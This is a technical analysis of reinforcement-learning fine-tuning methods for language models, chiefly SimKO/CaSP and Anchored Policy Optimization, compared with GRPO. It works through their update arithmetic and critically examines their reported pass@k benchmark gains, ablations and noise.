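At the published settings, smoothing barely changes most updates. Take four candidates with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and suppose the model draws the first in a correct response. The logit pushes, for an advantage of +1, are:

| Update | First (0.90) | Second (0.06) | Third (0.03) | Fourth (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.100 | −0.060 | −0.030 | −0.010 |
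| Smoothed, α = 0.01 | +0.093 | −0.057 | −0.027 | −0.010 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.027 | +0.003 | −0.010 |

At α = 0.01, rewarding the top-1 token still sharpens the distribution. Smoothing reduces the upward push on that token's logit by a constant 0.0067, which is 7 percent of the push when the token's probability is 0.90 and two thirds when it is 0.99. The push turns negative only when the probability exceeds 1 − α + α/N, or about 0.993. The logits of the second and third candidates rise only when their probabilities are below α/N, or about 0.0033.

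Peng and colleagues picture the result as a plateau, with the leading candidates at similar heights. For rewards to the top-1 token, the rule works more like a ceiling on that token and a floor under the next two. The levels depend on α, which Peng and colleagues set differently for each type of task:

| Task | α | Ceiling | Floor | Chance of drawing a branch at the floor in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
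| Logic | 0.005 | 0.997 | 0.0017 | 35% |
| Mathematics | 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.0033 | 57% |
| Programming | 0.05 | 0.967 | 0.0167 | 99% |

The last column assumes sampling at temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff. GRPO left the average rank-2 candidate with a probability of roughly 0.00034, at which the chance is only 8 percent, so the floor for mathematics matters under these sampling settings.

The floor makes no direct difference in the mathematics benchmarks, which use temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. With a single rival, those settings exclude the rival unless the top-1 token's probability is below about 0.85, so a branch at the floor is never sampled. The floor can still help during training, where the model samples at temperature 1. A group of eight responses includes a branch with probability 0.0033 about 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for a branch with probability 0.00034.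 If smoothing improves the benchmark scores, it must do so by slowing concentration earlier in training, so that rivals at more forks remain probable enough to be sampled in the benchmarks.

The entropy threshold also limits when the ceiling applies. If the top-1 token is at 0.993 and two others are at the floor, the position's entropy is only about 0.045 nats. Wang and colleagues' forking tokens began at 0.672 nats, so with that cut-off the position would get no smoothing. But in the 2026 version the threshold is a percentile within each response, so a fifth of the positions always qualify, however confident the model has become. The ceiling therefore matters mainly late in training, when most of a response is already close to deterministic.

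### When the candidates are equally good

The plateau has a better basis when updates are averaged over every token the model might draw. Suppose all candidates are equally likely to lead to a correct answer and every draw earns the same positive advantage A. The average smoothed target is (1 − α)p + αu, where u gives 1/N to each of the top N and nothing to the rest. Subtracting the current probabilities p leaves an expected push of

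α · A · (u(v) − p(v))

For the four candidates above, with A = 1, the expected push is −0.0057, +0.0027, +0.0030 and −0.0001. The push continues until the top three have equal shares. Without smoothing, the expected push would be zero.

GRPO, however, makes no update when a whole group is correct, so smoothing does nothing on problems that the model always solves. When half the group is correct, only that half contributes, and the push on the top-1 token shrinks from −0.0057 to −0.0028. Mixed groups can also run out. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instruction following and then on mathematics. Within 20 steps of the switch, the share of mathematics problems with both right and wrong answers among 32 attempts fell from 33.6 to 1.6 percent, which would have left smoothing almost nothing to act on.

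The pull toward equal shares is also weak compared with differences in quality between candidates. Suppose the success rate is about one half and the top-1 token has a probability of 0.90. If that token leads to a correct answer 1.6 percentage points more often than the others, the ordinary GRPO push on it cancels the smoothing. At a probability of 0.99, a difference of about 17 points is needed to cancel it. So smoothing mainly protects candidates that are nearly as good as the leader, and a clearly better candidate can still end up with almost all the probability.

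In the same example, noise in a single update typically moves the top-1 token's logit up or down by about 0.3, roughly a hundred times as much as the steady pull. At an isolated position, the pull would need about 11,000 draws to match the accumulated noise. One training step in the mathematics runs includes 8,192 responses, each with many forking tokens. The pull could therefore add up much faster if similar forks share weights, but nobody has measured whether it does.

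### Weighting the shares by probability

Equal shares give a runner-up with probability 0.30 the same amount as a third candidate with probability 0.002. Peng and colleagues also tried a variant, CaSP (softmax), that divides α among the top N candidates in proportion to their probabilities. In the four-candidate example, the first candidate would get 91 percent of the shared reward, the second 6 percent and the third 3 percent.

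Making the shares proportional to the candidates' current probabilities removes most of the smoothing. When the top N hold nearly all the probability, the shared part of the target is almost the same as the model's current distribution, and training toward the current distribution changes nothing. The update is then almost the ordinary GRPO update multiplied by 1 − α, or 0.99. The push on the first candidate is 0.099, compared with 0.100 under GRPO and 0.093 with equal shares. Proportional shares also remove the floor, because a lower candidate's logit falls whenever the model draws and reinforces the top-1 token, however rare the lower candidate has become.

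Yet the variant did slightly better than the standard method with 256 attempts and slightly worse with one. If its weights follow the current probabilities as described, this result casts some doubt on the idea that the floor or the pull toward equal shares produces the gain. The variant keeps the heavier penalty on top-1 tokens in incorrect responses, which may account for most of its effect.

### A toy problem with six right answers

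Peng and colleagues tested the full method on a small tree-shaped problem in which six token sequences earn a reward:

| Training | Rewarded sequences kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | – |
| With an entropy bonus | 6 | 0.48 |
| CaSP | 6 | 1.00 |

GRPO's result fits the earlier analysis, since the reward is the same whether the model always produces one correct sequence or spreads its probability over six. The entropy bonus probably did worse on accuracy because it rewards all variety, including among wrong sequences.

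*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that label smoothing becomes a confidence penalty, which rewards entropy, if the two distributions in its divergence term are swapped. The swap matters most for rare candidates. If the top-1 token has probability 0.9998 and two others have 0.0001 each, an entropy bonus of weight 1 pushes each rare token's logit up by 0.0009, while a smoothing term of the same weight that pulls toward equal shares pushes it up by 0.33. An entropy bonus therefore needs a large weight to bring back a candidate that has almost vanished, and across a whole vocabulary a large weight also lifts many bad candidates.

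CaSP's accuracy of 1.00 means that almost none of the probability was on wrong branches by the end of training. The leading candidates in the toy problem must therefore have been good ones by then, but this is not guaranteed in real text. The test also used both halves of the method, so it does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

Adding an exploration term to GRPO does not always preserve variety in real models, either. In *Guided-RLVR* (2026), two such additions, ENT and REP, produced less varied wording and equations than plain GRPO at every number of attempts tested.

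### Rewarding candidates that nobody has checked

The verifier checks only the response the model wrote. If a correct solution continues with "thus" and the runner-up was "suppose", smoothing also reinforces "suppose", although the check doesn't show that "suppose" would have led to a correct answer. Its high rank is only weak evidence that it would. When *Sparse but Critical* replaced tokens in the trained models' responses with plausible base-model tokens, accuracy collapsed.

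The lower-ranked tokens in the top three may be especially unreliable in a concentrated model. *Sparse but Critical* found that under the usual clipping limit of 20 percent, some of the trained model's third-ranked tokens had ranked much lower in the base model. When one or two tokens hold nearly all the probability, the third-ranked token can be one that was never a plausible alternative. Smoothing at N = 3 gives it the same share of the reward as the second-ranked token.

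The small α limits the damage. A bad candidate at the floor appears in about one draw in 300, and when it leads to a wrong answer, the penalty on that response lowers its probability again. Sharing reward only among complete responses that have passed the verifier would avoid the problem. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) does this by moving credit from common solution structures to rarer ones among the correct responses in a group. But it can reinforce a rare solution only after the model has sampled it, whereas top-N smoothing can support a branch that no response in the group took.

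### Branches outside the top three

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a useful branch outside the top-N candidates, but the evidence on where useful tokens rank mostly supports a small N. Wei and colleagues examined the 10 percent of positions where training had changed the next-token distribution most. At those positions, between 89.3 and 99.4 percent of the trained models' top choices were already among the base model's top three, in line with the figures from *Sparse but Critical*.

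The first token of a response, which can decide how the whole solution proceeds, was an exception. The opening token that Qwen3-8B-Base preferred on AIME problems after mathematics training had a median rank of 6 in the base model and an average probability of 4.5 percent. For the two models tested after instruction-following training, the median ranks were 14.5 and 18, and the average probabilities were 1.9 and 0.4 percent. Top-three smoothing at the start of training would have given these typical openings no share of the reward.

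Ordinary reinforcement can raise a token with a probability of 4.5 percent, because a group of eight responses will include it about 31 percent of the time. At 0.4 percent, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Below that, neither sampling nor smoothing helps much, and drawing more responses takes a lot of compute. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that rare correct paths tend to stay unsampled even in large groups, and instead uses strategy hints to help the model produce them.

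## Penalising the top token more in incorrect responses

The other half of the method concerns incorrect responses. If the model drew the top-1 token at a forking position and the response turned out wrong, Peng and colleagues multiply that token's ratio by a factor λ:

γ⁻ = λ · γ

The experiments use λ = 1.1 for mathematics and programming and λ = 1.05 for logic puzzles. The other tokens in the response keep their ordinary ratio. With λ = 1.1, if a top-1 token has probability 0.60 at the start of a round, a wrong response lowers its logit by 0.44, compared with 0.40 under GRPO.

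Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the extra penalty. First, a high-probability token otherwise receives little downward push on its logit, only 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Second, penalties on rarer tokens raise the top-1 token's probability, which is known as the squeezing effect.

The factor does very little about the first problem. It raises a push of 0.01 to 0.011, but penalising a token with probability 0.99 as strongly as one with probability 0.60 would require a factor of 40. Zhu and colleagues consider the small push an advantage because it protects basic grammar. If the top-1 penalty helps, it is probably by changing the balance between penalties on the top-1 token and on competing tokens.

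### Why a heavier penalty on every token is different

Averaged over many draws, the penalties at one position move the top-1 token's logit in proportion to

p₁(1 − p₁) × (f_rest − λ · f₁)

Here p₁ is the top-1 token's probability, f₁ is the share of responses that fail after that token is sampled, and f_rest is the average of that share over the other candidates, weighted by their probabilities. p₁ rises when responses fail after one of the other candidates and falls when they fail after the top-1 token.

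Suppose 48 percent of responses fail after the top-1 token and 50 percent fail after other tokens. In GRPO, where λ is 1, the bracket is 0.50 − 0.48, or +0.02, so the penalties concentrate probability. Doubling every penalty raises the bracket to +0.04, which concentrates probability faster. Multiplying only the top-1 token's penalty by 1.1 makes the bracket 0.50 − 1.1 × 0.48, or −0.028, so the penalties spread probability instead.

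Correct responses also affect the top-1 token's logit, and they too favour the candidate token that succeeds more often. With both kinds of response included and a success rate of about one half, the extra penalty outweighs GRPO's ordinary update only if the top-1 token's success rate is less than about 2.5 percentage points above its rivals'. If the lead is larger, the top-1 token still gains probability, but slightly more slowly than it would without the penalty.

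Peng and colleagues' conclusion that simply amplifying all penalties is ineffective is too strong, because the formula covers only the average direction of the updates. Zhu and colleagues' run with correct responses weighted at 0.1 made penalties ten times heavier relative to rewards. Peng and colleagues measured less concentration of probability in that run than with GRPO, which may be because correct responses added less noise.

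Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, also got gains from heavier penalties on whole responses. Their method, ACE, multiplies the advantage of an incorrect response by

1 + log(1 + eᶜ)

where c is the average log-ratio, per token, between the response's probability under the current model and under a frozen reference model. The idea is to punish errors that training has made more likely. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test, pass@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 91.3 percent under GRPO to 94.3 under ACE, averaged over five training runs. The untrained model scored 93.5.

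Much of ACE's extra penalty is uniform across errors, though. The factor is 1.69 for an error that is as likely as before, 1.74 if its tokens have become 10 percent more likely on average, and 1.64 if they have become 10 percent less likely. A variant that adds no extra penalty for errors at or below their reference probability reached 93.1 percent, so the selective part seems to help, and the uniform part may help too.

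### Scaling comes before clipping

The pseudocode multiplies the ratio by λ before clipping, so the clip acts on the enlarged ratio. With the usual clip range of 0.2, the gradient on a penalised token stops when this ratio falls below 0.80. For a top-1 token with λ = 1.1, that happens when the true ratio falls below 0.80/1.1, or about 0.73. A top-1 token that began the round with probability 0.60 can therefore fall to 0.44 before the gradient stops, instead of 0.48. With λ = 1.05, the limit on the true ratio is about 0.76.

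The extra room matters mainly for top-1 tokens of moderate probability. For a token's probability to fall to 0.80 of its old value, its logit must drop relative to the others by about 0.35 if the probability starts at 0.40, and by about 3.3 if it starts at 0.99. A single round is unlikely to produce the larger drop.

The lower clip limit stops penalties on rare tokens soonest, since a token with probability 0.01 reaches it after a relative drop of only 0.22. These penalties shift probability toward the top-1 token, so stopping them early may be why *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping at the lower limit raises entropy. Loosening the limit only for the top-1 token keeps this protection for rare tokens.

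### When the top token was right

A response can be wrong even when the top-1 token at a given fork was a good choice. For example, the model may have set up the right equation and then made an arithmetic error. GRPO penalises both steps equally, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, and the top-1 penalty increases the penalty on the correct step by 10 percent.

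Some evidence suggests that such penalties do harm. Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and measured how much GRPO raised the likelihood of the correct ones. The smallest increases came on questions whose incorrect responses were partly correct. But the likelihood of some correct responses rose even less when the model trained on correct responses alone, so penalties were not the only cause.

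In ordinary GRPO, reinforcement from correct responses offsets most of these false penalties, and the 2.5-point margin suggests that it still does with λ = 1.1. If a token clearly improves the chance of success, it appears in enough correct responses for its probability to keep rising, but a token that is only slightly better than the alternatives may become less likely.

*TTPO* (2026) does the opposite. It penalises only half the tokens in a failed response, chosen mainly for their low probability, on the grounds that high-probability tokens are usually correct in context. False penalties are a greater risk for TTPO because it applies GRPO only to failed responses, so reinforcement from successful ones can't correct them. Penalising only unlikely tokens protects correct steps, but it also pushes probability toward the top-1 token.

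Other methods try to find the error. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) has a judge model read a wrong response step by step. If the first error comes at the fourth of five steps, the response scores 3/5. A higher score earns a higher reward, but the whole response still gets a single reward. VPPO, the method of *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), treats the parts before and after the error differently. As *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes it, a model trained to grade reasoning steps locates the first error, and training rewards everything before it and penalises everything after. Both methods need a second model, whereas the top-1 penalty needs only a few lines of code.

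The entropy gate can also let through words that are only a choice of phrasing. If the model wrote "so" in a wrong solution, the extra penalty moves a little more probability to "thus", which neither helps nor hurts. Late in training, the gate may let through words the model is almost sure of, but the extra update to a word with probability 0.99 is only 0.001.

Penalising the top token more is riskier where the model is unsure but only one continuation is valid, such as the next digit of a sum. Suppose the right digit has probability 0.60 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while every other digit always fails. The right digit is now penalised more in responses that contain it but go wrong later. But the extra penalty cancels only about 3 percent of GRPO's average push toward that digit. It can never cancel more than 10 percent when every other token fails, so the model still learns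 the right digit.

### Two operations for two kinds of response

Peng and colleagues call their method asymmetric because it uses a different operation for each sign of the advantage. Swapping them would not serve the same purpose, because smoothing a penalty would make it raise the runners-up's probability less, and multiplying the reward for a top-1 token would speed up concentration.

The two halves also act most strongly at different stages. The table shows the average push on the top-1 token's logit at the settings for mathematics, assuming that half the responses are correct and that all candidates are equally good:

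| Top-1 probability | Push from smoothing | Push from the top-1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.0013 | −0.0120 |
| 0.90 | −0.0028 | −0.0045 |
| 0.99 | −0.0033 | −0.0005 |

The penalty has its largest effect while several tokens are still likely, and smoothing once one token has nearly all the probability. Smoothing also pulls the top three tokens toward equal probabilities, while the penalty raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token with almost no probability gains very little.

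GRPO's average update in this example would be zero, so both halves bias the gradient, by design, away from that of plain expected reward. As a result, they can hold back a top-1 token that really is slightly better. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* shows that several existing methods that reshape GRPO's advantages for pass@k implicitly maximise a substitute reward. One could read the top-1 penalty similarly, as a substitute reward that further penalises incorrect responses for using the most likely tokens. But the penalty factor depends on a token's rank, which changes during training, so the penalty may not correspond to any fixed reward.

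### Anchored Policy Optimization

The closest alternative appeared in February 2026, and the conference ICML lists it for 2026. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, also blame squeezing for the loss of variety. They leave updates from correct responses as they are, because they regard sharpening as necessary for single-attempt accuracy. In an incorrect response, they replace the ratio of every sampled token with

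γ_APO = λ · γ − β · (1/Z) Σ p(v)

The sum runs over an anchor set, the top-N tokens of a frozen reference model excluding the sampled token. Here p(v) is the current model's probability for token v, and Z is the total probability the reference model gives to the set. The defaults are λ = 1.05, β = 0.1 and N = 8.

The advantage is negative, so training lowers γ_APO. It can do this by lowering the probability of the sampled token, which Wang and colleagues call the push, or by raising the total probability of the anchor set, which they call the pull. They exclude the sampled token from the anchor set because it is often among the reference model's most likely tokens, and the pull would then raise the probability that the push lowers.

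The two terms are less distinct than they look. Eight tokens usually hold nearly all the probability, so raising the rest of the set amounts to lowering the sampled token. If the set holds everything except the sampled token y, the whole update at the start of a round is GRPO's ordinary penalty multiplied by

λ + β · p(y) / Z

Suppose the sampled token now has probability 0.98, and the reference model gave the alternatives a combined probability of 0.40. The multiplier is then about 1.3. If the token has probability 0.99 and the alternatives had only 0.01 under the reference model, the multiplier is about 11, and the push on the logit grows from 0.01 to 0.11. Dividing by Z thus removes much of the protection that high-probability tokens otherwise have. No entropy gate prevents this from affecting routine words.

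Clipping limits the damage. With the default settings, and before the sampled token's own ratio has moved, the gradient stops once the anchor set has more than 2.5 times its reference probability. In the last example, the alternatives could rise from 0.01 to 0.025 before the gradient stopped. Wang and colleagues argue that an ordinary KL penalty on departures from the reference distribution has no such limit, because it sits outside the clipped term.

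They describe the pull as an "elastic recovery" of branches that training has suppressed. But their derivation shows that the pull on each anchor's logit is proportional to the anchor's current probability, so it is weakest for the most suppressed branches. If the sampled token has probability 0.98 and Z is 0.40, an anchor that has fallen to 0.0001 gains about 0.00002 from the pull. Top-N smoothing would give the same candidate about 0.003 in a correct response, provided it still ranked in the top three.

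### What the coverage figures measure

Wang and colleagues chose eight anchors after a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took 1,000 random MATH problems, fed the model each written solution one token at a time, and checked whether the next token of the solution was among the model's leading candidates:

| Candidates counted | Share of solution tokens covered |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 83.84% |
| Top 4 | 95.52% |
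| Top 8 | 97.47% |
| Top 16 | 98.46% |

The test can't show, as they infer, that a model restricted to its top-1 tokens is bound to lose about 16 percent of valid reasoning paths. It uses one ground-truth solution per problem, so it measures how often the model's first choice matches that solution, not how many valid continuations exist at each position. A first choice that differs from the solution may be just as valid, and there may be other valid continuations even when the two match.

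They are also per-token figures, and small gaps add up over a whole solution. If coverage at each position were independent, only about 0.6 percent of 200-token solutions would stay within the top eight at every position. Most departures may change only the wording, but the test does not separate those from changes of method, so it gives limited support for stopping at eight.

### Results against GRPO, KL penalties and negative-only training

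Wang and colleagues trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 240 steps, with eight responses per problem. They tested them on five benchmarks, drawing 256 responses per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23, and 16 on MATH-500 and Minerva. Their "Pass@K" average therefore mixes pass@256 with pass@16. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
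|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.70 | 76.95 |
| GRPO | 48.68 | 76.56 |
| Incorrect responses only | 48.58 | 77.40 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 44.53 | 75.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on errors only | 46.79 | 75.05 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 50.67 | 78.07 |

The anchored model did best on both measures, though by modest margins. Its accuracy was 2 points higher than plain GRPO's. The lay summary on ICML's page for *Anchored Policy Optimization* cites a gain of up to 6 percent, which is relative to GRPO with a KL penalty. More than three quarters of the 1.5-point gain in pass@K comes from one extra problem solved on AIME 2024 and one on AMC23, because the average gives those small benchmarks the same weight as MATH-500.

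Applying the KL penalty only to incorrect responses recovered some of the accuracy lost with the full penalty, but the result was still below plain GRPO. So restricting the penalty to incorrect responses is not enough to match the anchored method, at least at the one KL strength tested.

On the other two models, the anchored method improved pass@1 over GRPO by less than a point. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised pass@K from 70.57 percent under GRPO to 73.38, above the base model's 71.92. GRPO had reduced pass@K far more for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 55.11 percent to 43.82. The anchored method raised it to 47.11, recovering less than a third of the loss, and GRPO with a KL penalty did almost as well at 46.95.

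For the Llama model on Minerva, probability was less concentrated after anchored training than after GRPO, as intended. The top-1 token's average probability was 0.849 after anchored training and 0.878 after GRPO, and entropy was 0.485 and 0.405 respectively. Responses also varied slightly more in wording and meaning.

### Which part does the work

The ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B change one setting at a time:

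| Setting | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| Default (λ = 1.05, β = 0.1, N = 8) | 50.67 | 78.07 |
| No pull (β = 0) | 48.86 | 76.26 |
| β = 0.01 | 50.40 | 77.38 |
| β = 0.02 | 50.16 | 78.56 |
| β = 0.05 | 49.54 | 78.40 |
| No extra push (λ = 1) | 49.24 | 76.90 |
| λ = 1.1 | 49.20 | 79.52 |
| N = 4 | 49.46 | 76.08 |
| N = 16 | 50.08 | 77.40 |

Without the pull, the method is GRPO with a 5 percent heavier penalty on every token in incorrect responses, and it scores almost the same as GRPO. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' view that uniform amplification achieves little, although 5 percent is a small increase.

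The other rows are harder to interpret. A tenth of the default pull gives nearly the full gain in pass@1, half the default gives much less, and the default gives the most. This irregular pattern suggests that training runs vary by about a point by chance, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs. The default also has the highest pass@1 of the nine settings on the same benchmarks used for the main results, so those results may be somewhat inflated.

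### A frozen candidate set or a moving one

Peng and colleagues take their candidates from the model being trained, while Wang and colleagues use a model frozen before training. Candidates from the current model change as it learns, so if training discovers a good continuation that the original model ranked twentieth, it can enter the top three and share in later rewards. But a good candidate that drops out of the top three loses the support that could help it recover.

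A frozen set keeps such candidates, but it also keeps the original model's mistakes, including plausible but harmful tokens like those in the swapping experiments of *Sparse but Critical*. Anchored Policy Optimization reduces this risk by using the reference model only to choose the set and scale the pull. Within the set, the pull follows the current model's probabilities, so tokens that training has nearly eliminated stay rare, whether they were good or bad.

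Wang and colleagues defend the limit of eight by arguing that correct paths outside the set are too improbable to be sampled. The opening tokens that Wei and colleagues studied are a counterexample. One model's preferred openings typically ranked outside the base model's top eight, yet at their average probability, about 14 percent of groups of eight responses would include one. Another model's preferred openings would typically fall within the top eight but outside the top three.

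Using a frozen model also means running it over every response. GRPO setups that compute a KL penalty already do this, but it is extra computation for methods such as DAPO that have dropped the reference model. ACE also depends on a frozen model, and Xu and colleagues suggest replacing it with a moving average of recent checkpoints. If used to choose candidates, this average would lose old branches more slowly than the current model while still picking up new ones.

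Wang and colleagues did not use SimKO as a baseline. The methods also differ in entropy gate, treatment of correct responses and training data, so we can't tell from the published scores which candidate set is better. A fairer test would run top-N smoothing and the top-1 penalty twice, changing only the model that supplies the ranking.

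## What the experiments on SimKO and CaSP show

Peng and colleagues tested their method mainly on mathematics. In the 2025 version of the paper, they used the three models in which they had measured concentration: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which they also trained on MATH. In the 2026 version, they dropped Qwen2.5-7B and added Qwen2.5-32B and some programming tests. The main scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are the same in both versions.

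At each training step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 problems. The method used the mathematics settings already described, except that the penalty factor λ was 1.05 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The tests covered AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. On AIME and AMC23, the researchers drew 300 responses per problem, and on the others 256, all at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks, as pass@1 / pass@256 in percent:

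| Model | Base | GRPO | SimKO or CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.8 / 76.4 | 41.7 / 76.1 | 43.4 / 80.5 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.2 / 68.9 | 23.3 / 69.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2025 only) | 26.6 / 76.4 | 38.4 / 72.3 | 38.9 / 74.3 |

SimKO beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@256 for all three models. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 4.1 points, and SimKO recovered about half of that loss. On the other two models, GRPO had lowered pass@256 by almost nothing, so there was little to recover. The Qwen2.5-7B base model still had a higher pass@256 than SimKO, as did a baseline that gives correct responses a tenth of their usual weight. That baseline reached 75.2 percent, but its pass@1 was only 35.9 percent.

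CaSP did better on Qwen2.5-32B. The model's pass@128 was 75.9 percent before training and 71.6 percent after GRPO. With CaSP, it was between 76.2 and 76.5 percent, slightly higher than before training.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CaSP's advantage over several other methods was mostly in first-attempt accuracy. Their pass@256 scores were within half a point of CaSP's, but their pass@1 scores were lower, at 39.5 percent for training on incorrect responses alone, 41.5 percent for the reweighted baseline and 39.8 percent for a method that trains directly for pass@k. KL-Cov came closest to CaSP on both measures together, with 42.5 percent pass@1 and 79.0 percent pass@256.

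Training with SimKO also changed the token probabilities in the intended direction. SimKO gave the top-1 token a lower average log-probability than GRPO, KL-Cov and Entropy-Adv did, and gave the second- and third-ranked tokens higher ones. It preserved more entropy at forking tokens.

### Where the gain comes from

Broken down by benchmark, the pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B look like this:

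| Benchmark | Problems | Base | GRPO | CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Minerva | 272 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

Nearly all of CaSP's 4.1-point lead over the base model comes from the two AIME benchmarks, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. On the other four benchmarks, the differences are all within a point and almost cancel out.

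With 256 responses per problem, pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once. On the three largest benchmarks, which have 1,447 problems in total, CaSP solved 36 more problems than GRPO and 8 more than the base model. So on the benchmarks with enough problems to measure coverage well, CaSP kept roughly the base model's coverage, while GRPO lost some. There is little sign that CaSP extended that coverage.

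### How much is noise

Peng and colleagues report no repeated training runs and give no error bars. They did, however, evaluate Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME three times for different purposes, apparently at the same sampling settings. The pass@256 scores differ considerably:

| Evaluation | AIME 2024, GRPO | AIME 2024, CaSP | AIME 2025, GRPO | AIME 2025, CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 72.3 | 78.0 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
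| Comparison of temperatures | 75.1 | 84.0 | 52.3 | 58.5 |
| Test with up to 1,024 attempts | 74.4 | 76.5 | 53.1 | 55.6 |

CaSP led in every evaluation, but its lead on AIME 2025 shrank from 12.5 points to 6.2 and then to 2.5. The last evaluation gives the smallest lead on both AIME exams, and it should be the most precise because it sampled the most responses per problem. Using the AIME scores from that evaluation in the six-benchmark average would cut CaSP's gain over GRPO from 4.4 points to about 2.2.

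CaSP's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 32.8 percent in the main results, 30.5 percent in the temperature comparison and 30.3 percent in the longest test. Random sampling probably doesn't explain all of these differences. The first two scores are each based on 9,000 responses, so chance alone should rarely separate them by more than about 1.4 points, but they differ by 2.3. A different checkpoint or a change in the evaluation software could account for the rest.

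Results on the larger benchmarks were more stable. In the temperature comparison, GRPO solved 19 fewer of the 1,447 problems than in the main results, and CaSP solved 12 fewer. CaSP therefore led by 43 problems in the temperature comparison, compared with 36 in the main results.

Results can vary between training runs, and evaluating the same model again can't measure that variation. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a different way to preserve alternatives, gives a rough estimate of it for first-attempt accuracy (pass@1). The paper ran four methods three times each on Qwen3-4B-Base. The standard deviation on a single benchmark ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. The paper also reports the standard deviation of the six-benchmark average for three of the methods, and it was 0.2 or 0.3 points. If the errors on different benchmarks were independent, the single-benchmark figures would suggest about 0.6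 for the average. By either estimate, CaSP's 1.7-point gain in pass@1 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is probably real, while the gains of 0.7 on Llama and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-7B could easily be chance.

The ablations also provide some evidence. Peng and colleagues trained twelve versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including the default, that kept the usual entropy gate but differed in other settings. All twelve beat GRPO on both pass@1 (42.4 to 43.4 percent) and pass@256 (78.9 to 81.1 percent), which is hard to attribute to luck unless the single GRPO run was unusually poor. On the three largest benchmarks, pass@256 averaged 80.2 percent for the twelve versions, compared with 78.3 for GRPO and 80.6 for the base model.

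*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports its pass@k scores with a spread, such as 53.3 ± 1.2 percent for DAPO on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts. That spread of 1.2 points is about a third of one problem, much less than the nine points by which CaSP's score on the same benchmark varied across evaluations.

### A thousand attempts

The test with up to 1,024 attempts reaches the range where base models usually overtake. On both AIME papers, GRPO was still ahead of the base model at 512 attempts and behind it at 1,024:

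| | Base | GRPO | CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1024 | 80.8 | 76.7 | 85.6 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1024 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 68.9 |

CaSP improves on the base model by about one and a half problems on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025, which Peng and colleagues call a large improvement. Its lead over GRPO is more convincing, at nearly five problems out of 60.

CaSP's lead on AIME 2024 rises and falls as the number of attempts increases. It is 3.3 points at one attempt, 7.1 at four, 0.7 at 128 and 8.9 at 1,024. The benchmark has 30 problems, so one or two hard ones can change the shape of the whole curve.

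### Which half does the work

The ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B remove one half of the method or change one setting. The last column averages pass@256 over MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench:

| Setting | Pass@1 | Pass@256, all six | Pass@256, three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Top-N smoothing only | 42.8 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| Top-1 penalty only | 42.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Both (default, N = 3) | 43.4 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
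| Both, N = 1 | 42.6 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| Both, N = 2 | 42.8 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Both, N = 4 | 43.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| Both, N = 5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Both, shares weighted by probability | 42.4 | 81.1 | 80.6 |

Together, the top-1 penalty and smoothing raise pass@256 by 4.4 points. The penalty alone raises it by 3.8 points and smoothing alone by 2.8. Most of smoothing's gain overlaps with the penalty's, so adding smoothing to the penalty brings only another 0.6 points.

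The N = 1 setting tests the top-1 penalty almost alone. With one candidate in the set, smoothing gives its whole share to the top-1 token. If the model drew that token, the update is the same as without smoothing. If it drew another, the top-1 token gets a small part of the credit, which works very slightly against the goal of spreading probability. Smoothing gives no support to alternatives in either case, yet this setting still beats GRPO by three points at 256 attempts.

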